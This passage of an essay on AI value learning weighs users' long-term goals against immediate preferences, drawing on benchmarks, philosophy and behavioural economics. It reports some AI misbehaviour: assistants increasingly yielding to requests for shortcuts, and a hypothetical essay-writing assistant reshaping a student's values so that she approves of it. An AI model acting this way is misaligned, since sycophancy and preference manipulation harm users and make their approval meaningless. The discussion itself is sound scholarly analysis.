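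Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, built a test that sets a long-term goal against an immediate preference. They started with conflicts from 100 areas of life, such as wanting reasons to buy something while needing to keep to a budget. They used GPT-4o to turn these into 250 detailed scenarios, which they call GoalPref-Bench. Each scenario specifies what the person wants in the long run, what she strongly prefers now, and some facts she doesn't know, such as how much debt she will have if she carries on. It also gives the assistant reasons to be honest and reasons to be agreeable.

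Qwen3 235B played both the assistant and the user, who was instructed to reject any advice that required effort and to keep asking for shortcuts. After each of ten rounds, GPT-4o mini judged whether the assistant was still supporting the goal or had started to accommodate the preference for shortcuts.

The assistant gave in more often as the conversation went on. Kelley and Riedl's estimate implies that each round multiplied the odds of giving in by about 1.4. At that rate, a hypothetical assistant that accommodated the preference 5% of the time in the first round would do so about 55% of the time by the tenth. Describing the user's age, income and personality to the assistant made no significant difference. But when the user argued from personal experience, the odds were about 4.6 times higher, enough to raise a rate of 20% to about 54%.

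Kelley and Riedl conclude that rich personal detail gives a model excuses to favor immediate gratification. Some of these details may have been good reasons to suggest something easier. If a client tells an adviser that she has cared for her mother since March and can't manage five workouts a week, the adviser should probably suggest two. The benchmark penalizes an assistant for offering an easier alternative that undermines the goal, and also for shifting markedly from its first answer.

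The design also settles in advance which preference should take priority. GPT-4o was instructed to make the goal genuine and the preference an obstacle to it, so no scenario features someone who has outgrown her goal and would be right to abandon it. An assistant that always put the goal first, like the strict rule that deprived the man of bacon, would get a perfect score. GoalPref-Bench can therefore test whether an assistant gives way under pressure, but not whether it weighs the two preferences well.

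Another of their experiments suggests that an assistant can be kinder without becoming more compliant. They took 250 requests for personal advice from Reddit and compared the answers nine models gave with and without a description of the user. The answers that drew on a description were more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons. They were also more likely to question how the user had framed her problem, and accepted the framing more readily in only 27% of comparisons. A developer who wants to raise l may not have to give up much of s.

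### Asking again later

The obvious remedy is to collect feedback later as well. Gebreegziabher and colleagues do this with BITE, but only to measure opinions, and they don't say which rating is right. If someone rates an answer 5 on Monday and 3 on Wednesday, a developer who trains on the average has chosen to weight the two ratings equally. That would be strange for the repealed policy, where Monday's rating rested on a mistake, but more reasonable if the rater had just been in a better mood on Monday.

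Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) set out a broader research programme in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" to mean training AI on immediate preferences while neglecting later consequences, and they trace its possible effects on thinking, relationships, emotions and identity. Some of these effects take far longer than two days to appear. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI tools brought early gains in productivity while the doctors' expertise gradually declined. Each use of such a tool might deserve a good rating, even if it were rated days later.

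Denton and colleagues want researchers to turn evidence of this kind into training objectives, but warn against copying recommender systems, whose operators often measured long-term value by whether users came back. Someone may return to a companion chatbot every evening because she has stopped seeing her friends. Denton and colleagues say that training should balance immediate preferences against long-term welfare when the two conflict, but they offer no rule for doing so. They don't want developers to ignore immediate preferences or impose one fixed idea of long-term welfare.

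Long-term effects are also difficult to measure. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes randomised trials in which people used chatbots for three to twelve weeks while researchers tracked outcomes such as loneliness, dependence and satisfaction with other relationships. Some participants drop out, and those who know that researchers are reading their conversations may not talk as they normally would. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would often get the results after replacing the model.

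Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, from least to most expensive. The first scores single answers for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty instead of resolving it too soon. The second comes from a model trained to predict, from part of a conversation, how things will turn out. The third comes from following people up and comparing whole courses of events, preferring those that end in less regret. The first two depend on the third, since only follow-up can show whether the features or predictions correspond to anything that matters to people.

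People can also think harder before they give a rating. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a language model discuss examples of an AI agent's behaviour with 30 people. It suggested which features they seemed to be judging by and others they might consider. Most participants were deciding whether an agent that gathers apples was behaving respectfully, and the rest were deciding whom a self-driving car should spare. A model given the record of this discussion predicted their judgements 9–12% more accurately than one built from their comments without it. But they made those judgements after the discussion, which may have shaped the opinions being predicted.

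### Approval from a changed person

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make later judgement a condition that an assistant has to meet. They represent a person's preferences at time t as θₜ, which changes as she uses the assistant. Let τ be the whole course of events up to a final time T. Their condition of reflective endorsement is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied she is with τ, judged by her final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. D is high if she would prefer some readily available change to what happened. In their account, this protects her from an assistant that satisfies her now and leaves her with regrets.

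It protects her much less if the assistant has changed the preferences she judges by. Suppose that at the start of the year, a student cares about doing her own writing at a level of 8 out of 10. One assistant would write her essays for her, and another would make her draft them herself. The figures are invented, and ε is 2.

| Assistant | How much she cares after a year | D by her final preferences | D by her original preferences |
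|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the essays | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Makes her draft them | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The condition has the same weakness as judging Paul's career by the values he would have as a banker. The assistant that writes her essays meets the condition because by the end of the year she hardly minds that she can't write, while the one that makes her draft them fails it because she now has higher standards and wishes it had pushed her harder.

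Her approval is evidence that the year went well only if she would have been less likely to approve of a bad year. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and she would approve of 90% of good years and 30% of bad ones. Her approval then raises the probability of a good year from 50% to 75%. If the assistant has influenced her so that she would approve of 90% of both kinds, the probability stays at 50%. Similarly, the woman who met one of the two philosophers would approve of the advice she followed whichever one she had met.

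Besides using endorsement, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as having no assistant, as Carroll and colleagues do with recommenders. They then cap the sum of the gaps over time. If the student would have stayed at 8 without an assistant, and each gap grows steadily over twelve months, the monthly gaps add up to 39 for the assistant that writes her essays and 6.5 for the one that makes her draft them, so a cap of 20 would exclude the first assistant.

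But the answer depends on the baseline. If all her classmates let machines write their essays, she might have drifted down to 3 even without the essay-writer. The totals would then be 6.5 for the essay-writer and 39 for the assistant that makes her write a draft, so the same limit would wrongly exclude the second assistant. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education. This would probably avoid the problem, but a designer who picks the tutor has decided what the student ought to come to care about. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction.

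The assistant must also not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that her preferences depend on. This condition would stop it from telling her that her writing was improving when it wasn't, but it could still frequently remind her of true things, such as how much free time she would have.

Kanwal and Tran call these conditions meta-preferences, but a designer sets them. A fixed limit would also prevent changes that the student would welcome. A better test of her final approval would use something she said before the changes began. The assistant could record in September what she would regard as a wasted year, then show her the note in June. She could still reject it, but she would know that she had changed her mind.

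### What the developers have written down

In the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, Anthropic says that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests, and that it does not want Claude to do this. In judging whether it is acceptable for someone to rely on Claude, Anthropic gives weight to whether that person would endorse the reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and can rely on Claude to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills.

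OpenAI takes a more procedural approach in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec. The assistant should consider the user's likely broader goals. If a request seems to conflict with them, the assistant should briefly and respectfully mention the concern, then respect the user's decision.

Neither company states how much a long-term interest should count against a present request. Suppose the man who likes bacon has told an assistant that he wants to be slim, and now asks for seven recipes for fried breakfasts. Under OpenAI's procedure, the assistant would mention his goal and then give him the recipes. Anthropic's idea of reflective endorsement could support the same response, or suggesting three recipes instead, depending on what Claude thinks he would say after reflection. Anthropic leaves that to Claude's judgement, but there may be no single answer to predict for someone whose view depends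 on how the question is worded.

Both companies try to guard against paternalism. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and warns it against moralising and condescension. OpenAI's protection is simpler, since the user makes the final decision. It is also easier to check, because anyone who reads the conversation can see whether the assistant did what the man asked after raising its concern, but can't check in the same way what he would have endorsed on reflection.

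Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one mode that it trains and tests for long-term well-being, and that users be able to choose an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks alongside them, or one that challenges them. They also say that an assistant that pushes back should briefly explain why in terms of the user's goals, and that the user should always be able to overrule it or leave the mode.

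Letting users choose a mode would give an assistant clear evidence of a person's meta-preference, but probably only for a minority, since few people change such settings. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels can steer people even when a mode is optional. They would leave the ordinary mode as the default, so a user who never opened the menu would keep getting answers shaped by what raters liked at the time.

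## People who regret their self-denial: the case against favouring the long term

If a developer found that raters' momentary likings were shaping an assistant, they could compensate by giving every user's long-term preferences extra weight. That would help people who indulge themselves more than they would like, but others have the opposite problem. They work through their holidays or save money they would rather spend, and later wish they hadn't. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Kivetz and Keinan (2006) call such choices hyperopic, after the medical term for long-sightedness. They argue that as time passes, people increasingly regret choosing virtue over pleasure, while their guilt about indulgence fades.

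### Regret from a distance

Keinan and Kivetz's *Repenting Hyperopia*, apparently an earlier draft, describes the studies in detail, though the published figures may differ. In one study, 63 airport travellers and park visitors recalled an occasion when they had to choose between work and pleasure. The researchers randomly assigned each person to recall an occasion from either last week or at least five years ago, and one when they had chosen either work or pleasure. Participants then rated their present feelings from 1 to 7.

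| Choice and feeling | Last week | Five or more years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Chose work: regret | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose work: missing out | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Chose pleasure: regret | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Chose pleasure: guilt | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Even the highest regret rating, 3.4, is below the middle of the scale. The study also compares different people recalling different occasions, rather than following the same people for five years. Most people forget an ordinary evening at the office, so if they still remember choosing work five years later, that choice may well have made them miss a wedding or a trip. That alone could make old regrets about work look stronger.

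Keinan and Kivetz reduced this problem in another study by asking about a fixed event. A week after the winter break, 69 students rated statements such as "I should have traveled more" and "I should have studied more", thinking of either that break or the previous year's. The average rating for regrets about missed pleasure, minus the average for regrets about neglected work and other virtuous choices, was −0.5 for the recent break and +0.7 for the earlier one. The students also rated whether they regretted too little self-control or too much, on a scale where 4 is neutral. They averaged 3.6 for the recent break and 4.2 for the earlier one, so after a year they leaned only slightly towards regretting too much. Twenty-four alumni at a reunion, looking back forty years, regretted their self-control considerably more than the students did.

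However, the alumni had all graduated and already had whatever careers their studying had led to. People can easily regret what they gave up for something they now take for granted. The reunion would not have included a student who spent every break travelling and failed her degree, and she might remember those breaks differently.

Keinan and Kivetz also asked 124 students to judge two people, one who had chosen chocolate cake and one who had chosen fruit salad. The longer ago the choice was, the more the students expected the salad eater to have the greater regret. Between one day and five years, their ratings of the cake eater's guilt fell from 3.8 to 1.8, but they didn't expect the salad eater to feel any more that she had missed out. In this case at least, fading guilt explains the change better than a growing sense of loss.

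This matters for a value learner because guilt may affect what people say they endorse. A man who feels guilty about yesterday's breakfast may tell an assistant that short-term values are less important, and the assistant may record this as a settled principle even though he would not say it a month later.

Thinking about distant regret can also change what people choose now. In an experiment in Keinan and Kivetz's *Remedying Hyperopia* (2008), 122 students chose whether to enter a lottery for a $30 drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to an entertainment guide. Of those who first considered which choice they would regret more in ten years, 68% chose the guide. Between 34% and 40% chose it in the other three groups, who considered regret tomorrow, considered regret at no particular time, or did not consider regret.

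The students who took the longest view therefore chose the most pleasure. A designer who asks how a woman will judge her choices when she is seventy may give more weight to a holiday, while one who reduces the weight of immediate pleasures will give it less. Both could say they are favouring the long term. Keinan takes the first approach in Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009), where she recommends that people consider what they will regret late in life. She adds that if someone expects to wish in ten years that she had finished a project on time, finishing it is probably right.

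But asking someone how she would look back on a choice in ten years favours whatever makes a good memory. She may need a bottle of shampoo this week, but she won't expect to remember it by then. A scheduler who could send her to Professor Long or Paul Kurtz could also influence her answer by choosing whether to ask about tomorrow or about old age.

For her University of Vienna thesis, *Let Your Older Self Decide*, Kastner (2014) repeated the lottery experiment online with 81 Austrians, replacing the guide with a concert voucher. The group that thought ten years ahead was the only one in which most people chose the concert. They chose it significantly more often than people who had not considered regret, but not significantly more often than people who had thought about the next day. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of distance. Kastner used one-tailed tests, which make significance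 easier to reach, and excluded 64 of her 145 recruits and a whole second sample. With about twenty people in each group, her result is weak evidence either way about the effect on choice.

Keinan and Kivetz accept that their argument has exceptions, since long-time smokers and compulsive buyers are likely to regret indulging. Keinan also suspects, from interviews, that it doesn't apply to overachievers who can no longer enjoy leisure or to hedonists who have no responsible decisions to regret.

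Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Eun Huh (2020), in *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, object to the common practice of treating self-control as abstinence from pleasure. They define a self-control failure as a choice that violates one of a person's own overarching long-term goals and that the person expects to regret. By this definition, eating cake is not a failure for someone whose long-term goals it doesn't violate. A system that labels desserts and holidays "short-term" and reduces their weight for everyone would therefore correct many choices that are not failures of self-control.

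### People who find it painful to spend

Some people may be hyperopic much of the time. Haws and Poynor (2008), in *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer*, developed a measure of aversion to indulgence as an individual trait and found it distinct from high self-control. The best evidence on the prevalence of hyperopia concerns money.

Rick, Cryder and Loewenstein (2008), in *Tightwads and Spendthrifts*, asked 13,327 people four questions about how their usual spending compares with how they would like to spend. They classified 24% as tightwads, who feel so much distress at paying that they spend less than they would like to. Another 15% were spendthrifts, who feel too little distress and spend more than they would like to, and 60% had little conflict between their usual and desired spending. People's scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.72 between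 measurements more than a year apart.

These shares depend heavily on who answered. Most participants were *New York Times* readers who had followed a link from a column about research on the pain of paying. Among the 154 readers of a Canadian newspaper, tightwads outnumbered spendthrifts by 36% to 6%, but among 193 viewers of a Philadelphia news programme, spendthrifts outnumbered tightwads by 29% to 19%.

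Suppose that spendthrifts would want a system to take 0.3 off the weight of their pleasures, tightwads would want it to add 0.3, and everyone else is content. A default that takes off 0.3 is right for the spendthrifts, wrong by 0.3 for the contented majority and wrong by 0.6 for the tightwads. With no adjustment, the error for the tightwads would have been only 0.3. The default that minimises the average squared error is the average of what people want, so with the shares in the whole sample the best reduction would be

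0.15 × 0.3 − 0.24 × 0.3 ≈ −0.03

Because the result is negative, the system should slightly increase the weight of pleasure. With the shares among the Philadelphia viewers, it should instead reduce that weight by 0.03. Both adjustments are tiny compared with those that individual tightwads and spendthrifts need.

A tightwad could correct the default by stating her own view, but it would take several answers. If the default of 0.3 counts as four answers, as in the earlier example, she would have to ask four times for an extra 0.3 before the system stopped reducing the weight of her pleasures, and only her fifth answer would begin to raise it.

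Watching what a tightwad buys would not reveal the problem, because she spends like someone who is simply frugal. Rick and colleagues found that tightwads reported more pain when spending, while frugal people reported more pleasure in saving. The two feelings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). Two women may each leave a large sum in the bank, one because she loves seeing it grow and the other because she can't bear to pay for the trip she wants.

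Some people even give up money to commit themselves to pleasure. Rick and colleagues cite a study in which women chose between $85 in cash and a spa package worth $80. Most of those who said they would take the spa package said they would otherwise spend the cash on things like rent or groceries. Like a gym contract, the package restricts a later choice, but here the woman expects that she would otherwise be too prudent.

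This is good evidence against reducing the weight of pleasure by default, but not against using meta-preferences. Rick and colleagues identified tightwads by asking people how they would ideally like to spend, so a system that followed each person's endorsements would let tightwads spend more. Whether the system should follow those endorsements depends on why an endorsement deserves any authority.

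### Why should a desire about desires count for more?

In "Free Agency" (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt's use of second-order desires to decide which desires are really a person's own. Suppose the woman with the television series wants to watch, wants to sleep, and also wants her wish for sleep to win. The third desire is about the other two, but that doesn't make it more truly her own. She might not care whether she acts on it, or might wish she could stop disapproving of herself. A third-order desire would raise the same question.

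Frankfurt had said that a person can end this series by identifying decisively with one of her desires. Watson replied that this would be arbitrary unless something explained why that commitment had special authority. He instead distinguished what a person wants from what she values. When the woman judges that sleep is the better use of the night, her judgement is about how to spend the night and need not mention her desires. A value-learning system that searched only for preferences about preferences would therefore miss a remark like "my health matters more than television", which may be better evidence of how she wants to live.

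Frankfurt returned to the problem in 1987 and compared it to checking a sum. Someone can reasonably stop checking once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person can stop reflecting when she has no remaining conflict and expects further thought not to change her mind. This is a good reply to the charge that stopping is arbitrary, but it gives authority only to endorsements that would survive more reflection, so it doesn't cover the woman who would agree with whichever philosopher she met first.

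A fuller defence starts from the role endorsements play in a person's life. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioral Welfare Economics*, DesRoches describes Joe, who is committed to his health and must choose between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. Following the philosopher Valerie Tiberius, DesRoches says that such a commitment is stable, and that Joe feels positively about it and thinks he has good reasons for it. It guides many of his choices over time, and he uses it to judge how his life is going. A passing desire for cake does none of this. DesRoches allows that preferences based on such commitments might count as a kind of meta-preference, but their authority comes from the commitment, not from being about other preferences.

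Endorsements can also be better informed than cravings. A craving only compares having cake with not having it, whereas a judgement about how to eat may take in Joe's health, his enjoyment and what he has learned from previous lunches. If it does, a system has a reason to give the judgement extra weight that doesn't depend on the judgement's level. This avoids Watson's objection, but the system has to find out how much Joe considered, because "Health comes first" may sum up ten years of experience or just be something he read that morning.

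### When the impulse is better than the principle

Even a stable principle can be worse than the impulse it condemns. In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), Jonathan Bennett discusses the episode in Mark Twain's novel where Huck helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck was raised to believe that this is stealing from Jim's owner. His conscience troubles him so much that he sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men looking for runaways, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. He isn't proud of this and concludes that he is too weak to do right.

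Huck would have chosen his conscience if asked which of his motives should prevail. A system that followed that choice would have helped him betray his friend. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves credit for what he did because he was responding to Jim as a person, even though he could not have put this into words or defended it. On her account, people sometimes respond to good reasons that their considered judgements leave out.

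One might object that this shows only that Huck's impulse was morally better, and that a system serving one person's preferences has a different task. But another of Arpaly's examples doesn't involve duties to others. Emily believes that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she grows restless and sad. The work doesn't suit her talents, and she has little in common with the people who enjoy it. One day she quits on an impulse, calls herself lazy, and feels a relief she can't explain. Arpaly argues that quitting may be more rational than staying, because Emily's feelings responded to facts about her life that she didn't take into account when she judged that she should stay.

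An assistant that put the long term first would have urged Emily to stay. She would have sincerely agreed, since the doctorate was her plan and she saw her reluctance as a weakness. The chat-assistant benchmark that treats every preference for an easier path as an obstacle to a genuine goal would have marked this advice as correct.

These cases do not show that impulses are generally wiser than principles. A manager who instinctively dislikes foreign applicants but believes in treating everyone fairly has the same structure of motives as Huck, and the levels of their preferences do not distinguish the two, yet in the manager's case the principle is better. Bennett advises keeping one's principles but checking them against one's sympathies. This would require influence in both directions, which Armstrong's 2018 rule formally allows, since any value can endorse or oppose any other. In practice,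 though, Huck condemns his sympathy for Jim on grounds of conscience and never criticises his conscience out of sympathy, so a system that collected only what he said would record disapproval in one direction.

### The long run as a standard of welfare

Economists have had a similar dispute about present bias. In "Doing It Now or Later" (1999), Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin judge how well off people are from what they call a long-run perspective. They imagine an earlier date on which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later dates without present bias. In the formula used earlier, this means setting β to 1. By this measure, the person with β = 0.6 who takes 10 today instead of 15 tomorrow has made herself worse off by 5. One attraction of this view is that it matches what she would have planned on any previous day.

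Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who have criticised paternalism based on behavioural economics, call this choice of standard arbitrary. If someone's preferences are inconsistent, at least one must change to make them consistent, but the inconsistency does not show which. The person in the example discounts rewards by 40% for the first day of delay and not at all for later days. Setting β to 1 would make her consistent, but so would discounting by 40% for every day of delay. To her, the later 15 would then be worth the same as 0.6 × 15 = 9 a day earlier, so she would take the 10 whether she chose in advance or on the day.

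Consistency cannot settle the matter, because discounting at a constant 40% a day is also consistent. However, few people would endorse that rate once they saw that it makes a reward of 100 a week from now worth 100 × 0.6⁷, or about 2.8, today. This gives a designer some reason to move β towards 1, but no reason to move it all the way, since the person may think that the present deserves a little extra weight.

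B. Douglas Bernheim refuses to favour either point of view without independent evidence that one involves a mistake. He suggests that people planning from a distance may overintellectualise an experience, and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. In the framework he developed with Antonio Rangel, one option is clearly better for a person than a second only if she would never choose the second when both were available, whatever the circumstances. The framework therefore ranks neither option above the other for the person who plans to wait for 15 but takes 10 on the day.

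This avoids taking sides, but it gives no answer in exactly the cases where a value learner needs a default. The household assistant has to either start the next episode or not, so it can't leave the two options unranked. Bernheim's caution supports asking the woman, or making the assistant's choice easy to reverse, but it doesn't determine how much weight her long-term and short-term preferences should get.

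Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the idea that there is a true preference to recover. In a 2016 paper they argue that behavioural economists often picture a person as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell that makes errors, and expect that removing the errors will reveal what the inner agent wants. They say psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

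DesRoches explains Infante and colleagues' argument using the example of Joe. The philosopher Daniel Hausman had supposed that Joe truly prefers fruit to cake, because he cares about his health and appearance and regrets his sugar binges. Infante and colleagues add that Joe also values life's small pleasures, and thinks there is a time to be resolute and a time to be spontaneous. He may judge that it is a time for spontaneity when he sees the cake on display, and regret eating it when he looks in the mirror. He attends to different things that matter to him in each place, so anyone who treats the Joe at the mirror as the real one has to show that the Joe in the cafeteria reasoned badly.

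DesRoches tries to answer without an inner agent. He gives Joe only a normal ability to deliberate and a commitment to health. Joe could keep this commitment by drinking a litre of water before lunch to weaken his craving, or by resolving to eat the fruit and doing so. DesRoches argues that the second strategy is better because it spares Joe the discomfort of the water. But Joe eats the fruit in both cases, so the comparison shows only which way of keeping his plan is less unpleasant. It can't show that he should keep the plan today if he also values spontaneity. If he is as committed to enjoying life as he is to his health, he still needs to decide how much weight to give each.

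The inner-agent criticism therefore still applies to a system that claims to have discovered Joe's real preference by subtracting his biases. It applies less to Armstrong's synthesis, because he openly constructs a utility function instead of claiming to find one. But a system built this way would mislead Joe if it told him that it knew what he had really wanted all along.

### Meta-preferences that nobody has examined

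If endorsements help to construct the result, poor endorsements will produce a poor result. The critic who commented on *A theory of human values* that many people's meta-preferences are terrible also worried that Armstrong's method would lock in the values derived from them. If someone grew up believing that all pleasure is shameful, a stable utility function could preserve that belief, even though she might have abandoned it at thirty.

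The critic hoped that people would first learn to settle philosophical questions reliably, as they gradually learned to do science, but feared that competition to build powerful AI would leave no time for this. The critic also asked about a person who plans to use philosophy to work out his values. A system following that meta-preference would have to do philosophy well itself. Armstrong replied that the system would more likely produce a result that made sense to the person but was less coherent than he would like. Armstrong considers this adequate and doubts that an ideal result exists.

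Weights answer part of the objection, just as they protected a strong liking for dessert. Suppose that Huck's sympathy for Jim has a weight of 0.9 and his belief that he should return Jim has a weight of 0.5. His view that feelings should give way to conscience has a weight of 0.6 and fully opposes his sympathy. Full subtraction reduces his sympathy to 0.3, which is below 0.5, so a system would help him turn Jim in. The 2018 averaging reduces it only to 0.6, so Jim goes free. This is better than strict precedence, under which Jim would have no chance, but his freedom depends on whether the system averages over orders.

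Weights also protect only desires that are already strong. If Huck had met Jim that morning, his sympathy might have weighed 0.4, and either rule would have sent Jim back. People who deny themselves out of guilt face a similar problem, because they may report a weak desire for pleasure when they have a strong one. Armstrong said he was working on how to handle meta-preferences that people hold confidently but ignorantly. A system can give these less weight only if it can recognise them.

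Using a person's "ideally considered" preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because Franklin and colleagues' point that requiring calm is itself a meta-preference also applies to requiring full information. Suppose a system is trying to predict how a tightwad would like to spend if she had full information. It could show her vividly what she will miss by staying at home every summer, or what it is like to be poor at eighty. Both pictures could be accurate, and they could lead her to opposite conclusions. If the system uses her present views to choose how much of each to show, her unexamined principles still influence the result. Using her ideal views would require knowing them already, and if the designer chooses, the result depends partly on the designer.

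This limits what idealisation can do, but some idealising conditions are less doubtful than others. Almost everyone would want a system to correct their mistake about whether a pan was hot, and most would want it to ignore a preference that someone had deceived them into holding. A designer can rely on conditions like these without claiming to know what a perfectly reflective version of the person would want. These conditions would remove some meta-preferences based on ignorance, but probably not Huck's, since his belief that he should return Jim doesn't rest on a simple factual mistake.

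The objection about unexamined principles is therefore strongest when a person holds such a principle firmly and the desire it suppresses is weak. If the weights stayed open to revision, she would be less likely to be stuck with the principle, because the system could adjust if she changed her mind. This would help less with pleasures that are available only once, such as the winter breaks during which alumni in Keinan and Kivetz's study said, forty years later, that they had been too disciplined.
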